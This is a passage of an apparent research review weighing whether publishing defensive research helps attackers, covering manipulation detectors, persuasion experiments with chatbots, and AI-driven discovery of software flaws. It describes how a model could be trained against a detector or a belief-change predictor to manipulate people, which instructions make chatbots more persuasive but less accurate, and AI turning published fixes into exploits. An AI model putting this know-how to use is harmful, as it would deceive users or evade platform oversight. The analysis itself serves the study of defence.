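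Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, which include threats, while false and misleading claims were harder to remove. The penalty also made the models less persuasive. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27% with the penalty, compared with about 75% without it. The same model set the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the measured reduction may come from tactics it could no longer recognize.

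In the first part of the experiment, the models became manipulative without any detector, because invented evidence helped persuade the juror. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists other sources of feedback, such as clicks, users' reactions and other models' opinions of how persuasive a text is. Someone can therefore train a manipulative model without a manipulation detector, but someone trying to get past a particular platform's filter would gain a lot from a copy of it.

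### Detector scores and changed minds

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether detectors' scores match what happens to people. In their taxonomy, PUPPET, they first judge whether an attempt at influence is manipulation by how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether the manipulator tailors it to the person. They then judge how wrong the attempt is by whether the hidden aim helps or harms the person, how vulnerable the person is, whether the person can undo the result, and how much power the manipulator has over them. For example, a chatbot might tell a lonely user that it can be the one place they turn to, because its maker wants people to spend more time with it.

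In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim in some of the conversations. Detection methods from four earlier studies, including MentalManip, barely predicted how far the ratings moved. The best predictor was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This result supports the idea that a generator trained on a manipulation score would mostly learn to look manipulative. It is also a problem for defenders, who want to find the conversations that change people's minds.

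Shen and colleagues then had models predict the change in belief directly. The best result was a correlation of 0.46, with an average error of about 14 points. An auditor could use such predictions to find chatbots that push their users toward the maker's interests. A trainer could also use them as a reward signal for changing users' beliefs, and they would probably work better for this than any of the manipulation detectors. Better predictions would therefore help both people trying to detect manipulation and people trying to build manipulative chatbots.

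### Keeping detectors private

There seems to be no public report of a real manipulation campaign that used a published detector, either Grover or a later one. That is only mildly reassuring, because text written to pass a detector looks like any other text that passes it. But many manipulators may not have needed a detector, since asking a model for subtler persuasion was enough to make its text harder to detect in the Persuaficial tests.

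If a platform keeps its detector private, attackers can't use it to score unlimited drafts. They can still post messages and see which ones stay up, but this is slow and may get their accounts banned. Privacy helps most when a platform relies on one detector, because an attacker who learns to evade it can do so everywhere the platform uses it.

Secrecy mainly harms people the detector wrongly accuses. Shill and Nandi could measure false flags because they could run the detectors themselves. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. A company might not have looked for that error, and a student accused of cheating could not have found it alone. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a government labels its critics' writing as propaganda. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) warns that language technology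 can serve censors and help identify anonymous dissidents.

A platform could publish how it built its detector and how often the detector is wrong for different groups of writers, while keeping secret the exact model it uses as a filter. It could also let independent testers run a limited number of their own texts through the detector. A tester can measure a false-flag rate to within about two percentage points with a thousand texts, far fewer than an attacker would normally need to use the detector's output as a reward for training a model to evade it. Researchers who build a detector only to study manipulation have less reason to keep it secret, because an attacker gains little by learning to evade a detector that no platform uses.

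## Measuring how persuasive language models are

Researchers can measure how persuasive a language model is by asking people for their opinion on an issue, having them chat with a model that argues for one side, and asking again. They mostly do this to warn governments and the public. But to learn how persuasive a model could become, they have to try different ways of making it more persuasive, and a propagandist can learn from their results which one worked best.

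### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats averaged about nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

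The instructions given to a model greatly affected how persuasive it was. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points toward its position, while one told to present facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Instructions to draw out people's own views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, worked worse than the simple instruction.

Training helped small models most. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of a 51% gain from training seems to come from this case. The average gain was 2.3 points for the open-weight models and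 0.6 for models that their makers had already trained heavily.

The team also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when instructed to present facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 9.4 points and 16%.

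False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Each additional claim of any kind moved people about 0.3 points further. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22 claims per conversation instead of six, and a model making 22 claims for one side of an argument probably runs out of good ones. A separate study of voters in the US, Canada and Poland also found that the effect came mainly from the number of factual claims, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*.

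A large campaign could have found some of this out by itself. Campaigns already test their messages, and *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects a 2024 article that draws on a large archive of their experiments. Suppose people's answers vary by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.3-point gain from better instructions, a campaign would need about 1,200 people for each set of instructions, which a national party can afford. But arguments tailored to a person's age, politics and opinions gained only 0.4 points over ordinary ones, and detecting that would take about 35,000 people in each group.

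Large campaigns therefore mostly learned from the paper that tailoring wasn't worth the effort. Small groups that run fake accounts learned more, because they couldn't have paid for either test, and they can copy an instruction to use facts at no cost.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against 56 top competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

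The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance. The AI had been writing 294 words almost instantly, and when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' own pace, its lead over them disappeared.

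Human persuaders can't copy AI's advantage, which is writing long replies quickly. People who already use AI for persuasion learned that such replies work, but chatbots write them anyway.

A final experiment compared AI with professional fundraisers who had worked for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. A charity could have learned this from its own testing, since it sees how much money each conversation raises. Political campaigns can't see how individuals vote, which makes their own testing harder, so they gain more from published research.

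### PersuasionBench and the company tweets

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper test. The team, mostly at Adobe, collected tweets from company accounts and matched them into 1.57 million pairs. In most pairs, the same company had made nearly the same point twice within 45 days, in different words, and one tweet got more likes. The model being tested picks the more popular tweet or rewrites the weaker one. The team released the data and the tests, called PersuasionBench and PersuasionArena.

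It also trained a fairly small model on the tweets. That model picked the more popular tweet about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. Another AI model judged the rewritten tweets, and its ratings imply it would prefer the small model's tweet to GPT-4o's about 58% of the time. But the researchers had trained the judge on the same data and in much the same way as the small model, so it may have favored a model that resembled it. Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion, because people can like a funny tweet without changing their minds.

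Big advertisers probably learned little from PersuasionBench, since they have their own records of clicks and sales. They have good reason to keep them, because Singh and colleagues found that at one Fortune 500 company, the budgets marketers gave to more than 1,000 advertisements were barely related to how well the ads did. Newcomers gained more, because Twitter had closed the service that the team used to collect the tweets, and they could not have rebuilt the collection themselves. That advantage didn't last long, since two years later commercial models given only a written instruction were beating champion debaters.

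### Practicing on simulated listeners

Cheng and You's exercises, mentioned earlier, began as a test based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the persuader never lies but decides in advance what evidence the listener will see. Suppose three of 12 proposed bridges are good, and a voter supports a bridge only if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being good. With no other information, she opposes all 12. The builder then commissions reviews that approve every good bridge and a third of the bad ones, which makes six approvals. The voter knows how lenient the reviews are, but half of the approved bridges are good, so she supports all six.

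In the test, one model argued for a claim and a second model, the listener, gave its opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the argument. Cheng and You trained a small model on this test, using the listener's change of opinion as the reward. Over three rounds of argument, the small model moved the listener 0.38 points after training, up from 0.21 before. It also did better against two listeners it had not practiced on.

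The listeners were all AI models. The researchers did not test whether the trained model could persuade people, though 45 people separately judged whether the listener's reactions to the arguments were reasonable. The gain from training was also small next to the 1.27 points that DeepSeek-R1, a bigger open-weight model, moved the same listener without the training. A propagandist would therefore have gained more by downloading DeepSeek-R1 than by copying the experiment.

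Simulated listeners are becoming more realistic. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives its listeners formulas for the ways people misjudge evidence. For example, if a juror thinks a defendant is 40% likely to be guilty and the evidence should raise that to 80%, a stubborn juror might go only to 60%. Small models that practiced on a mix of such listeners were 2.5% to 12% more persuasive than models that practiced only on perfectly rational ones. The researchers hope lawyers will train against such simulations and AI companies will use them for safety tests. With accurate enough simulations, a campaign could replace much of its testing on real voters.

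### What defenders gained

Regulators learned that they can't judge how persuasive a model is by its size. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the EU's AI Act and a California bill sorted models by the amount of computing used to train them. Hackenburg and colleagues then showed in 2025, with real people, that a small model trained to persuade could match a far larger one. Campaigns that learned this privately would have had no reason to tell a regulator. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the 2025 study with the University of Oxford and others, according to the university's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

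AI companies now test how persuasive their own models are. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o as "medium" in its safety evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic published a collection of claims and arguments for measuring how persuasive its models were. Researchers at Stanford later used the collection to test whether labels protect readers, and Cheng and You used it to train models to persuade.

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello et al. had people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in that theory weakened, as did their belief in unrelated ones. In a later experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT argued with people about economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves.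 After three exchanges, about a third had completely reversed their view. However, the method can also work against true beliefs, and other researchers have used chatbots to talk people into conspiracy theories.

### Why there is no patch for people

Publishing a weakness in human judgment is harder to justify than publishing a software flaw, because the weakness is harder to fix. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox with one update that protects everyone who installs it. No update can make people less impressed by a long list of facts, and one that did would cause harm, because the same tendency lets people learn from a doctor or give up a conspiracy theory. Defenders have to reach people one at a time, and the protection may wear off.

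Persuasion wears off too. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to almost nothing. The effect on donations disappeared after four or five months. A propagandist would have to keep talking to the same people to maintain the effect, and few people may want a 14-minute political conversation with a stranger outside a paid survey.

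### Labels and warnings

The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label might still have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points, but the results rule out a large reduction. Calling the model an expert may also have made the message more persuasive.

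Warnings about persuasion worked better in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political chat, some people read a short notice saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate and may be instructed to persuade or present one side. The notice cut the change in people's opinions by 48% on average, without significantly lowering their trust in AI. Also telling people which side the model would take had no additional effect.

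The benefit looks smaller in points. Warnings reduced the opinion change by about 2.1 points, from about 8.4 without a warning, so the reduction could be closer to a quarter. The researchers measured opinions right after the chat, so a warning's effect may not last. People may also stop reading a notice that appears every time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites brain-imaging evidence that people are more likely to disregard warnings that interrupt another task.

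Warnings had much less effect in a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The 2,012 participants chose a free e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did. When people using the chatbot got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 56% still chose one, and the drop from 61% could be due to chance. An online shop with such a chatbot could have learned within days how well promotion works from its own purchase records. The experiment was more useful to regulators, who can't see those records.

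Shoppers may have had little reason to resist, since a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other. Most of those who had chosen to keep their book instead of taking $1 made the same choice after the researchers told them which books the chatbot had promoted. People with a political opinion are more likely to want to defend it.

Warnings that a chatbot is biased can also protect false beliefs, and a politician who dislikes being fact-checked can issue them. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This cut the chatbot's effect by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more.

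Prebunking, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation in advance, comes closest to an update for everyone. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. *AI Watchdog* cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which such training made people better at judging what to believe without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, people learned to recognize emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from posts and videos. Chatbots persuade mainly by presenting many facts, so learning to spot emotional tricks may not help much against them.

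### Changing the models instead

Government limits on how AI companies and campaigns use personal data would protect privacy but probably do little about persuasion. Tailoring messages to individuals never added more than one point to their effect in the 2025 experiments, and Argyle et al. (2025) also found little benefit over a single generic message. Both results come from short studies, so they don't rule out a larger effect from a chatbot that can draw on a year of conversations with its user.

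Developers could train their models to make fewer false claims, which readers are bad at spotting. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt that the persuader had lied. More accurate models would probably persuade nearly as well, since the number of claims matters more than their truth. People would hear fewer falsehoods, but a model can still mislead by leaving things out, as the builder of the bridges did.

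An AI company can make such a change for all its users at once, as Mozilla does with a fix. The change would not reach open-weight models, though, and the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in 2025 shows that a propagandist doesn't need a large model.

A messaging platform could limit how much text an account can send to strangers and how fast, whichever model writes it. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to the debaters' pace cut its effect from about 14 points to about 10. A propagandist could still use thousands of accounts at once, so the platform would also have to check that each belongs to a different person.

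## Estimates of the net effect and what the cases have in common

Nobody has calculated the net effect of persuasion research or the other kinds of defensive research described so far. The closest attempts come from computer security, where researchers have argued since 2004 about whether finding and publishing software flaws prevents more break-ins than it causes. Their calculations don't fully apply to elections or arms races, but they show which facts matter most.

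### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* considers a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. It compares what happens if the researcher reports the flaw with what happens if they keep quiet.

If a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it, the program's maker publishes a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker would use it secretly until somebody noticed. The maker would then publish a fix, and the public wave of break-ins would follow anyway.

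Let *S* be the damage from the secret break-ins, *W* the damage from the public wave, and *p* the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. The expected damage is *p* × (*S* + *W*) if the flaw is kept secret and *W* if it is reported, so reporting reduces the expected damage only if *p* × (*S* + *W*) is greater than *W*. If the secret break-ins do as much damage as the public wave, *p* has to be above 50%. If *p* is only 6%, the secret break-ins have to do nearly 16 times as much damage as the wave. Rescorla thought they would usually do less damage than the wave, because few attackers know about a secret flaw and heavy use soon exposes it.

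*p* depends on how many flaws the program has. If it has 50 and people will eventually find 40, somebody would probably have found this one too. If it has 50,000, hardly anyone would have come across this one, and fixing it leaves attackers almost as many to choose from. Nobody can count hidden flaws directly, so Rescorla checked whether people were finding fewer of them as programs got older, which would be expected if the flaws were running out.

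He used a public database of flaws, most of them reported between 1997 and 2002. He found no clear slowdown in the discovery of flaws in Windows NT 4.0 and three other operating systems. He then grouped about 1,400 flaws by the year they first appeared, and the discovery rate clearly declined only for those from 1999. When he pooled all the flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he estimated that it took about two and a half years to find half of them.

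If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, *p* is close to zero and every report does harm. If the supply is slowly running out, attackers would find every flaw eventually, and reporting one only brings the damage forward. Economists usually count future harm as smaller than present harm. If a loss next year counts 3% less than the same loss today, reporting is worthwhile only when an attacker's discovery does at least 12% more damage than a researcher's. If it counts 12% less, the threshold is 52%. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large in either case, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them.

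He made an exception for research on new kinds of flaw and on automatic discovery. The AI searches of 2026 only partly fit this exception. Anthropic and Mozilla developed new methods of automatic discovery, but used them to find and publish hundreds of fairly ordinary flaws, the practice he doubted.

### Evidence that flaws run out

Rescorla's database often gave the wrong age for a flaw, because people tended to check only recent versions of a program. Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with more careful data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They searched the record of every code change to find the version in which each flaw first appeared.

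Of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already present at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain. But it took more than two and a half years to find the first half of the 87, and the researchers estimated that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end.

They did not know how many people were looking, so part of the decline could reflect lost interest. Rescorla had the opposite problem, since a steady rate of discovery could come from a growing number of people searching a shrinking supply of vulnerabilities. OpenBSD is also a favorable case. The researchers chose it because if even this project had not improved, less careful ones presumably had not either. It did improve, but that is little evidence that less careful projects have.

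*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD. Mozilla's argument that flaws will run out therefore had some historical support even before AI was used to find them.

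### How often attackers would have found the flaw anyway

Soon after Rescorla's paper appeared, a critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

RAND, an American think tank, later studied a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Other people found about 5.7% of them within a year. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. In the Black Hat talk *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, one of the study's authors stressed how much the interval matters. The average zero-day in the collection stayed secret for 6.9 years.

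Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. RAND also measured only how often secret flaws became public. It would not have counted a flaw that a Russian and an American agency both found and kept secret, so attackers may know about more flaws than the 5.7% suggests.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures by counting serious flaws that two separate parties had reported before the fix became public. About 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws had a second finder. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.4% (two of 57) for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three points higher for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates that Google's own testing machines filed automatically.

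The two studies differ by more than the gap between 5.7% and 12.7%. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report, so about 6% or 7% of all the Chrome flaws were found again that quickly. RAND found that less than 1% of flaws were rediscovered within three months. Bug hunters probably find the same flaws as each other because they often use the same tools to search the same programs for the same bounties. Secret collections may consist mostly of flaws that are hard to find.

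Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found that 8.6% of flaws in public releases of Chromium, the basis for Google's Chrome, were reported more than once, as were 9.3% for Firefox. They concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes attackers' work harder. But bug hunters, the companies' own staff and attackers tended to find different types of flaw, so a second report from a bug hunter is weak evidence that an attacker would have found the flaw too.

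Hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency give some evidence of what attackers hold. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That would put the rate of rediscovery at 20%, but they warn against relying on such a small sample.

All these figures date from before AI could search code well. GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt, which suggests that people using similar models will now find the same flaws much more often than people working by hand did.

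### A worked sum

Rescorla's comparison is easier to use with three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found and used a flaw if nobody had published it, *q* the chance that attackers turn a published fix into an attack, and *u* the share of systems that still lack the fix when they do. An attack on an unpublished flaw can reach every system, while an attack on a published one can reach only the share *u*. If we weight each attack by the share of systems it can reach, an unpublished flaw leads to *p* attacks on average and a published one to *q* × *u*, so publication helps if *p* is greater than *q* × *u*.

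If *p* is RAND's yearly rate, rounded to 6%, 100 unpublished flaws lead to six attacks. By the middle of 2026, attackers had exploited 1.3% of the flaws known to have come from AI searches. If *q* is 1.3% and half of all systems are still unpatched, 100 published flaws lead to 100 × 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.65 attacks, so publication prevents about five. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 Firefox fixes, or 44%, into working exploits. If *q* is 44%, 100 published flaws lead to 22 attacks, so publication adds 16. The number of attacks is the same with or without publication when *q* is 12%.

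The table shows the result for other values of *u*. For a browser that updates itself, *u* might fall to 5% within weeks, while 90% might be realistic for home routers.

| Systems still unpatched | Attackers exploit 1.3% of fixes | Attackers exploit 44% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 fewer attacks per 100 flaws | 4 fewer |
| 50% | 5 fewer | 16 more |
| 90% | 5 fewer | 34 more |

None of these results is an estimate of the effect of publication. The 1.3% includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A restricted model achieved the 44% on one part of the browser, tested alone, with fixes the researchers had chosen for it. Real attackers also would not use every exploit they could build. The 6% is based on how often people rediscovered flaws, and not all of those people were attackers.

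The "5 fewer" result is also a little unfair because it compares a loose count with a strict one. The 6% includes every flaw that somebody else found, while the 1.3% includes only recorded attacks. If recorded attacks used one in ten of the flaws that attackers found, *p* would be 0.6% and *q* × *u* would be 0.65%, so publication would make almost no difference. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it shows how easily the benefit can disappear. At 5% unpatched, publication helps whether both counts are loose or both are strict.

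The net effect also depends on the time span. RAND's rate reaches 40% after 14 years, and at that value of *p*, publication prevents 18 attacks even if attackers exploit 44% of the fixes and half of all systems are unpatched. If attackers' AI will soon find everything that defenders' AI finds now, *p* is close to 100%, and the only choice left is whether defenders learn about the flaw first. Rescorla would reply that later attacks are better than earlier ones, but this argument is weaker when the delay is a few months instead of several years.

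The 50% figure is not pessimistic for companies and public bodies. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's latest data on flaws that attackers were already using. Organizations had left 60% to 70% of these flaws open a week after detection, however mature their security teams were. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Teams closed the flaws they got to about as quickly as before, but the number of cases rose by 78%, so they got to a smaller share.

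Sistany adds that the flaws organizations leave open are probably worse than average. Teams fix the easy ones first, and the hard ones are often mistakes in how the parts of a system trust each other, which are valuable to attackers. He admits there are exceptions, such as flaws in how a program reads files, which can be easy to fix and still sell for high prices. If he is right, each unpatched system does more damage than the calculation accounts for.

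### What makes publication useful to defenders

The sum covers only software, but Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that apply to any field. For attackers, the factors are whether they could discover the knowledge themselves, whether they would share it with each other, whether they read research, and how much more they would need to act on it. For defenders, the factors are how many more people would start working on a defense, whether an effective defense is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

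Research on nuclear weapons scores poorly on almost all of the factors that favor defenders. If scientists had published details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities, but no better able to protect their own. Research on viruses can help defenders more, provided that a vaccine is possible. A report of a software flaw helps them most, because the developer learns from it exactly what to fix.

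Publication can also help by warning defenders. The warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which ones matter. A report on a 15-year-old flaw in Firefox is useful for this reason. The warning adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse, because defenders already know about it. A general warning that chatbots could write propaganda was once useful, but governments and platforms now learn almost nothing from it.

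How much each side invests can matter as much as what either side knows. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled ground invasions and attacks on software flaws. In both models, as both sides spend more, the added spending favors attackers at low levels and defenders at high levels. In an invasion, when both armies are small, the defender cannot cover a long border, so the invader can find a gap, but once both are large, the defender can guard all of it.

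The earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws follows the same pattern, since the number of flaws that attackers can use rises before it falls. Defensive research that makes both sides better at searching for flaws can therefore do harm this year and good a few years later.

This reasoning works only if defenders can eventually cover everything. Mozilla may come close with a new version of Firefox. Nobody can do it for a router whose maker has stopped writing updates, however much AI improves. Full coverage seems to have no clear meaning in politics, since research will never exhaust the arguments that might change a voter's mind.

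### Safety research and general ability

Defensive research can also do harm by making AI more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how closely safety and general ability go together, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to do two years earlier. They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, based on standard tests, and compared it with the model's results on safety tests.

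Scores on many safety tests rose almost in step with general ability, including tests of moral knowledge and of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others, such as scores for resisting deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, had little relation to general ability. By one measure, more capable models were less safe because they knew more that could help someone hack a system or build a weapon.

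A close match may mean that the safety scores would have risen anyway as companies built better models, so it doesn't show that safety researchers made the models smarter. In that case the research did little harm but also less good than it seemed to, and an estimate of the net effect has to count both. The models of 2024 are now well out of date, so the method is more useful than the exact results.

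A model's skill at finding software flaws seems to track its general ability closely. Mozilla's system found far more flaws in Firefox once it had a stronger model. Research on how to use models for defense still matters, but its effect is hard to see next to the gains from stronger models, which help attackers just as much once they get equally capable ones.

### Official and expert judgments

Public assessments usually address whether AI as a whole favors attackers or defenders, so they bear only indirectly on which side defensive research favors. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, left open which side would benefit more.

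The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the main US scientific academies, is more definite. Its experts expect attackers to gain in the near term. AI can shorten much of an attacker's work, such as looking for targets and flaws, but defenders still have to coordinate people, check alerts and install fixes without breaking anything. The experts think AI could make defense fundamentally stronger in the longer term if governments and companies keep investing and cooperating. They expect restrictions on access to advanced models to give defenders more time but not to last, which fits the record of Project Glasswing so far.

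The academies make no formal findings and write that the field has no widely accepted way to measure AI's hacking ability, so their forecast is an informed opinion. It agrees with the 2025 forecast by Guo and colleagues, but the two are not independent because they rely on much of the same reasoning about why attack is easier to automate.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. He collected nine reasons from earlier work why attackers might have the advantage and nine why defenders might. For example, attackers choose when to strike and need only one success, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens inside it. He then considered how AI might affect each reason, along with 48 other features of conflict between computer networks. He arrived at 44 expected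 effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders.

Lohn also shows that people mean different things by the balance. Some compare what each side spends, some the damage done, and some how easily a small country can threaten a large one. A bank might spend twice as much on security as it did ten years ago and lose half as much to thieves. Attackers would then be ahead if judged by spending but behind if judged by damage. Spending is also hard to compare, since published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of up to a million. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask whether a particular change helps defenders than to settle who is ahead.

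Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay from April 2026, takes an optimistic view but names five things that nobody knows yet:

1. how well AI can find flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret
2. how much better AI will get at writing secure code
3. how quickly AI can produce reliable updates, and how quickly customers will install them
4. how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find, and how far attackers will work together
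5. whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on

Some new evidence on secret source code comes from Mythos Preview, which did well on Windows without seeing the source. But it was working from flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, which is easier than finding new ones. Verizon's figures on updates are discouraging. Updates and the supply of flaws also decide the result of the worked sum, since they largely determine *u* and *p*. The sum leaves out the possibility that attackers could manipulate defenders' AI, which could turn a tool that scans every change to a program into a way into the program.

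### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the four questions: who can use the results, what people would have had otherwise, how fast each side acts, and whether anyone can repair the harm.

| Case | Who can use the results | What attackers or rivals would have had anyway | Who acts faster | Can anyone repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Anyone, though few outsiders could run the systems | General models with similar skills within about a year | The teams that built the systems | Yes, by fixing the flaws |
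| Firefox fixes | Anyone who reads the public code | Some of the flaws, by searching | Attackers, within hours or days | Yes, once users update |
| Project Glasswing | About 200 chosen organizations | Similar models, probably within a year | Partners, who find flaws faster than maintainers fix them | Yes, except on devices that get no updates |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Everyone, including rival developers | Most of it for large companies, less for governments | Unknown | No |
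| Machine forecasters | Governments that buy or build one | Similar accuracy on ordinary questions after about six months | The government with the faster system | No, once a war has begun |
| Detectors of manipulation | Anyone with a copy | Other feedback, such as clicks | Attackers, if they can test unlimited drafts | Partly, by changing the detector |
| Persuasion experiments | Anyone who reads the paper | Most of it for large campaigns, less for small groups | Persuaders, who can copy an instruction at once | Only a little, with warnings |

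In most of these cases, the people who might do harm would have had a similar ability within about a year anyway. Defensive research seems to save them time more often than it gives them an ability they could never have had. The cases differ mainly in what defenders can do with the same time.

In software, defenders can use published research to remove a flaw for good. Attackers can't use a flaw that Mozilla fixed in April against anyone who has updated since. Publishing a little early can therefore be worthwhile, even if it helps some attackers in the meantime.

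People are much harder to protect than software. No update is coming for them, so *u* in the sum stays close to 100%, and publication brings no fix to offset the help it gives persuaders. Publishing a result does almost no harm if persuaders would have learned it anyway. Otherwise it mostly helps them, though regulators and AI companies also learn from it. The damage may still be smaller than in software, because changes in opinion mostly fade within months, while the theft of medical records can't be undone.

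A race can't be patched the way a software flaw can. A government that reads an alarming forecast may hire thousands of people and build new data centers, and its rivals will respond to those even if the forecast is later corrected. The United States, for example, went on building missiles for years after it learned that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Only an agreement between the rivals can undo this harm, and agreements take years and depend on trust, which a race destroys.

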